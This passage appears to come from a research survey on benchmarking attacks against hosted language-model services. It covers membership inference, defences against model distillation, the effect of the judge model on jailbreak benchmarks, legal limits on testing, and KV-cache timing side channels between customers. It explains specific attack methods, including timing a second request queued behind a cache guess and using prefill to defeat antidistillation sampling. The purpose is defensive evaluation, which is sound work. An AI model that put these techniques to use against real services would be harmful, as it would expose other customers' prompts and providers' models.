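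Other researchers have built new benchmarks for membership inference on language models, including *CheckMIABench* (2026) and *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *OLMo-Detect* controls for confounders, which are differences, such as date, that could explain a result. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2. Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so researchers know which texts are members and can pick non-members that match them in date, source and style.

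Zhou and colleagues argue that fine-tuning data is at greater risk than pretraining data because fine-tuning data sets are small and contain many duplicates. Contracts that reuse the same clauses fit that description, so weak results on pretraining data should give the construction company little reassurance.

### Services that change between tests

A provider can change a hosted service at any time, whereas a downloaded model stays the same from one test to the next. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes to what customers can see and do, including the restrictions on token probabilities. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also removed prefill, a feature that let customers write the opening words of the model's answer.

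Anthropic documented that change, but customers do not hear about every change. Some of the results in Wu and colleagues' audit of resellers changed within three weeks.

Libon and colleagues recommend testing a defence again whenever the interface changes. To detect unannounced changes, a benchmark could include a small set of fixed questions that testers ask before every run. If the answers have changed, the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

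### Automated judges

Jailbreak benchmarks usually rely on a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. Zhou and colleagues point out that the results therefore depend on the instructions given to that model and on the model itself, which changes over time.

The effect is largest when attacks rarely succeed. If a share *s* of attacks really succeeds, and the judge recognises a share *h* of the successes but wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the reported success rate is

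s·h + (1 − s)·f

Suppose 5% of attacks succeed and the judge recognises 90% of them. If it also wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes, the benchmark reports a success rate of 14%. If a newer judge makes that mistake for only 2% of failed attacks, the reported rate drops to 6.4%, although the defence is no better than before. Organisers can limit this distortion by fixing the judge's version, keeping the original answers, and having people check a random sample of its decisions.

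### Permission to test

Providers' terms forbid distillation, so a benchmark that involved copying production models would require its users to break those terms. Liu and colleagues avoided this in MEA-Bench by using only models that anyone can download.

New laws could add to the risk. CNAS reports that a US bill against model extraction, H.R. 8283, passed a House committee unanimously in April 2026. It targets foreign "entities of concern", not universities, but the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that badly drafted measures against distillation could make ordinary academic benchmarking a crime.

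Some researchers have proposed safe harbours, in which a provider promises not to sue or ban people who test its service in good faith. Many companies already have a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, which is the closest existing equivalent, but Piao and colleagues found large gaps in these policies.

Legal risk probably explains the lack of shared benchmarks less than the other obstacles do. Most of the attack and measurement studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed included a production service, so many researchers test these services despite the risk. But a benchmark carries more legal risk than a single study, because its organisers invite strangers to repeat the attack for years.

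### Quiet test machines

A benchmark that runs only on the researchers' own machines avoids the legal problem, but its results may not apply to a busy commercial service. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this for the leak in which a fast reply reveals that someone else's text is in the prompt cache, using a vLLM server that ran an 8-billion-parameter model and had real users throughout.

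The study measured the leak by how far apart the reply times for cached and uncached text were, relative to their spread:

d = (average uncached time − average cached time) / spread

With only the real users' traffic, *d* averaged 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two simulated customers sent requests continuously, and increasing their number to eight made no further detectable difference. On a system of two linked machines, *d* also fell, from 3.42 to 0.51. Two trials with another serving program, SGLang, were inconclusive.

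Abu Bakar concludes that tests on a quiet system can exaggerate how reliable an attack would be, but does not claim that heavy traffic is a defence. Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that this caution was justified. When they replayed recorded production traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity, a different attack still worked almost every time. Abu Bakar's attacker timed the reply to its own guess, while Sun and Xiao's watched the requests queued behind the guess. The two studies used different machines and traffic, so their results are not directly comparable, but a benchmark that included only Abu Bakar's older attack would have made a busy server look much safer than it was.

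### Specifying the attacker

Two studies can use the same model and data and still disagree about a defence, because they assume different attackers. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Few stated a threat model, so the team had to infer most of them from the experiments. Some papers stated a threat model but did not follow it in their experiments. Only a small fraction of the attacks were comparable with each other.

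For distillation, Libon and colleagues propose that every test specify how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions the attacker has, and what the interface allows. They showed why this matters by retesting antidistillation sampling, the defence that favours words likely to mislead a model trained on them. In the original test, the attacker asked each of 5,231 maths questions once and trained a copy on the answers. The defence cut the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original model's by 20%.

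The retest changed the attacker a little at a time:

- Deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training recovered much of the lost accuracy. This takes no extra queries.
- Doubling the number of queries, so that the attacker could ask again after a wrong answer, recovered almost all of it at the three weakest settings of the defence.
- Using prefill to start every answer with the word "First" added about five percentage points. With enough queries, the copy then did nearly as well as one trained on undefended answers, at every setting that kept the original model reasonably accurate.

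The same defence could therefore look strong on a service without prefill and useless on one with it.

Libon and colleagues also suggest a fair way to set the number of queries an attacker gets. The defence makes the model wrong more often, so honest customers also have to repeat questions, and the attacker should get as many queries as an honest customer would need. If the defended model answers 70% of questions correctly, an honest customer needs at least 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries per question on average. For 5,231 questions, that is about 7,500 queries.

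In a June 2026 position paper, Kurmanji and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate distillation attacks and defences together, under the limits of a real interface. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the proposed benchmark would separate four tasks: collecting answers, training on a fixed set of answers, detecting the copier, and intervening. This would show where a defence works. A copier might fail because the provider spotted its queries or because the answers were poor training material, and a single accuracy score would not distinguish the two cases. Kurmanji and colleagues have not built the benchmark, so nobody knows yet whether the tasks can be separated in practice.

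### Tuning to the test

People are tempted to tune their defences to any fixed benchmark. A filter trained on AgentDojo's standard template could block every copy of that template but miss the same instruction worded differently. Public audits have the same weakness, since a dishonest provider can recognise their questions.

Hidden test cases, such as TrojAI's, help with part of this, but those drawn from known attacks do not test a defence against an attack someone invents after reading how it works.

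*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replaces the fixed list with language models that attack over several turns and adjust to the responses. At least one attack succeeded in 15 of its 21 scenarios. But the attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so the benchmark complements human testers rather than replaces them. Most pairings of the newest models also had only five attempts, so a defence that fails on 45% of attempts would still survive all five about one time in 20.

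Adaptive attackers also make scores from different years harder to compare, because attackers improve over time. A benchmark can report two scores, one against a fixed set of attacks and one against whatever new attackers can devise. The fixed score shows progress on known attacks, but only the adaptive score is evidence of how well a defence would hold up.

### A benchmark for leaks between customers

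Leaks through a shared prompt cache are a good subject for a first benchmark, because the organisers know what is in the cache and can score attacks without a judge. The example settings below are based partly on what recent attacks required.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Serving software | Fixed versions of vLLM and SGLang, each with the same two public models |
| Customers | One victim, one attacker with several accounts, and recorded traffic from other customers at zero, a quarter and half of capacity; in some runs the victim and attacker share a reseller's account |
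| Secret | A text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens |
| Attacker's budget | 3,000 or 12,000 requests a minute, enforced every second |
| Leakage | How well the attacker can tell from one guess whether the secret is in the cache, over 200 runs with it and 200 without |
| Speed | Wait for the first word and requests handled per second, compared with fully shared and fully separate caches |
| Adaptive round | Eight weeks for outside teams to attack the published defences |

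**The leakage measure.** In half of the runs, the construction company's assistant sends the opening of a contract. In the other half, it sends random text of the same length. The attacker has a copy of the contract's opening and must decide after one guess whether it is in the cache. Sun and Xiao score this by

advantage = P(answers "cached" when it is) − P(answers "cached" when it is not)

An attacker who answers "cached" in 99% of the first kind of run and 1% of the second has an advantage of 0.98, while random guessing gives an advantage of 0. With 200 runs of each kind, the margin of error is at most about 0.1, so detecting smaller leaks would take more runs.

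**What the attacker can watch.** The benchmark must let the attacker time all of its own requests and read its usage data, not just time the reply to its guess. Serving programs work in steps, each with a token limit. Suppose the limit is 2,000 and the attacker sends a 2,000-token guess followed by a tiny second request. If the guessed text is not in the cache, processing it fills the whole step and the second request waits for the next one. If it is in the cache, the program skips nearly all the work and both requests fit into the same step. The attacker can therefore tell from the second request's timing whether the text was cached, even if the provider has disguised the timing of the first.

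Sun and Xiao used this method against published defences. Those that disguise only the reply to the guess failed, leaving the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Random delays left the advantage above 0.98 on a loaded server, although delays of the same size had worked in a simulation in *Governing the KV Cache*. *CacheSolidarity* marks who owns each stored text, and those marks leaked information, giving the attacker an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. The test in *CacheSolidarity*, against an attacker who guesses names, could not have exposed this leak. *Mirage*, which disguises the timing of replies once it detects probing, is an obvious candidate for the same test.

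**Traffic.** The number of customers matters less than how often they send requests, because another customer's request can spoil the attacker's measurement. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and the measurement takes *w* seconds, the chance that none interrupts is

e^(−λw)

For a 1,024-token secret on a server at half capacity, Sun and Xiao give a rate of 2.27 requests per second and a measurement time of about 0.098 seconds. The measurement then has an 80% chance of finishing without interruption, which would fall to 64% at twice that request rate. Very heavy use can also protect customers by filling the memory, so that the server deletes stored text sooner. Abu Bakar cites an earlier attack that recovered less text once there were more than about 200 simultaneous users.

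One reading took a short burst of requests, ranging from 20 for a 4,096-token secret to 176 for a 256-token one. If enforced every second, a limit of 3,000 requests a minute allows bursts of 50, and a limit of 12,000 allows bursts of 200. The lower limit would rule out the attack on the shortest secrets but not on the longest ones. A benchmark that reported results under both limits would show providers how much protection the stricter one gives, though an attacker can also spread a burst over several accounts.

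A benchmark needs to compare a defence's speed with that of both separate caches and a fully shared cache, since the defence can look fast beside the first and slow beside the second. Abu Bakar reports that SafeKV reduced the extra wait on a 235-billion-parameter model from 50.41% to 11.74%. Such a figure depends on how often customers send the same text, so every defence must be tested on the same recorded traffic.

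Sun and Xiao also prove that if an attacker within the request limits can learn nothing about which texts are in the cache, then no customer within those limits can get faster replies because of text that other customers sent. The provider can still save computation. If a defence appears to give customers that extra speed without any leakage, the organisers should suspect that their attacks missed something.

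After the fixed tests, the organisers would hold an adaptive round, in which they publish each defence's code and invite outside teams to write new attacks within the same budget. They would run the submissions on secrets and traffic recordings that only they had seen, and report the highest advantage that any attack reached. Successful attacks would join the fixed set in the next edition. The organisers would need prize money, since few people will spend weeks trying to break someone else's defence unpaid.

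A smaller check on production services could follow, with the providers' permission. Zhou and colleagues want benchmarks to cover both kinds of system, and Sun and Xiao's results come from servers the researchers controlled. Gu and colleagues have already shown a safe way to do this by using their own accounts as both victim and attacker and sending random letters, so the test did not require reading any real customer's prompt.
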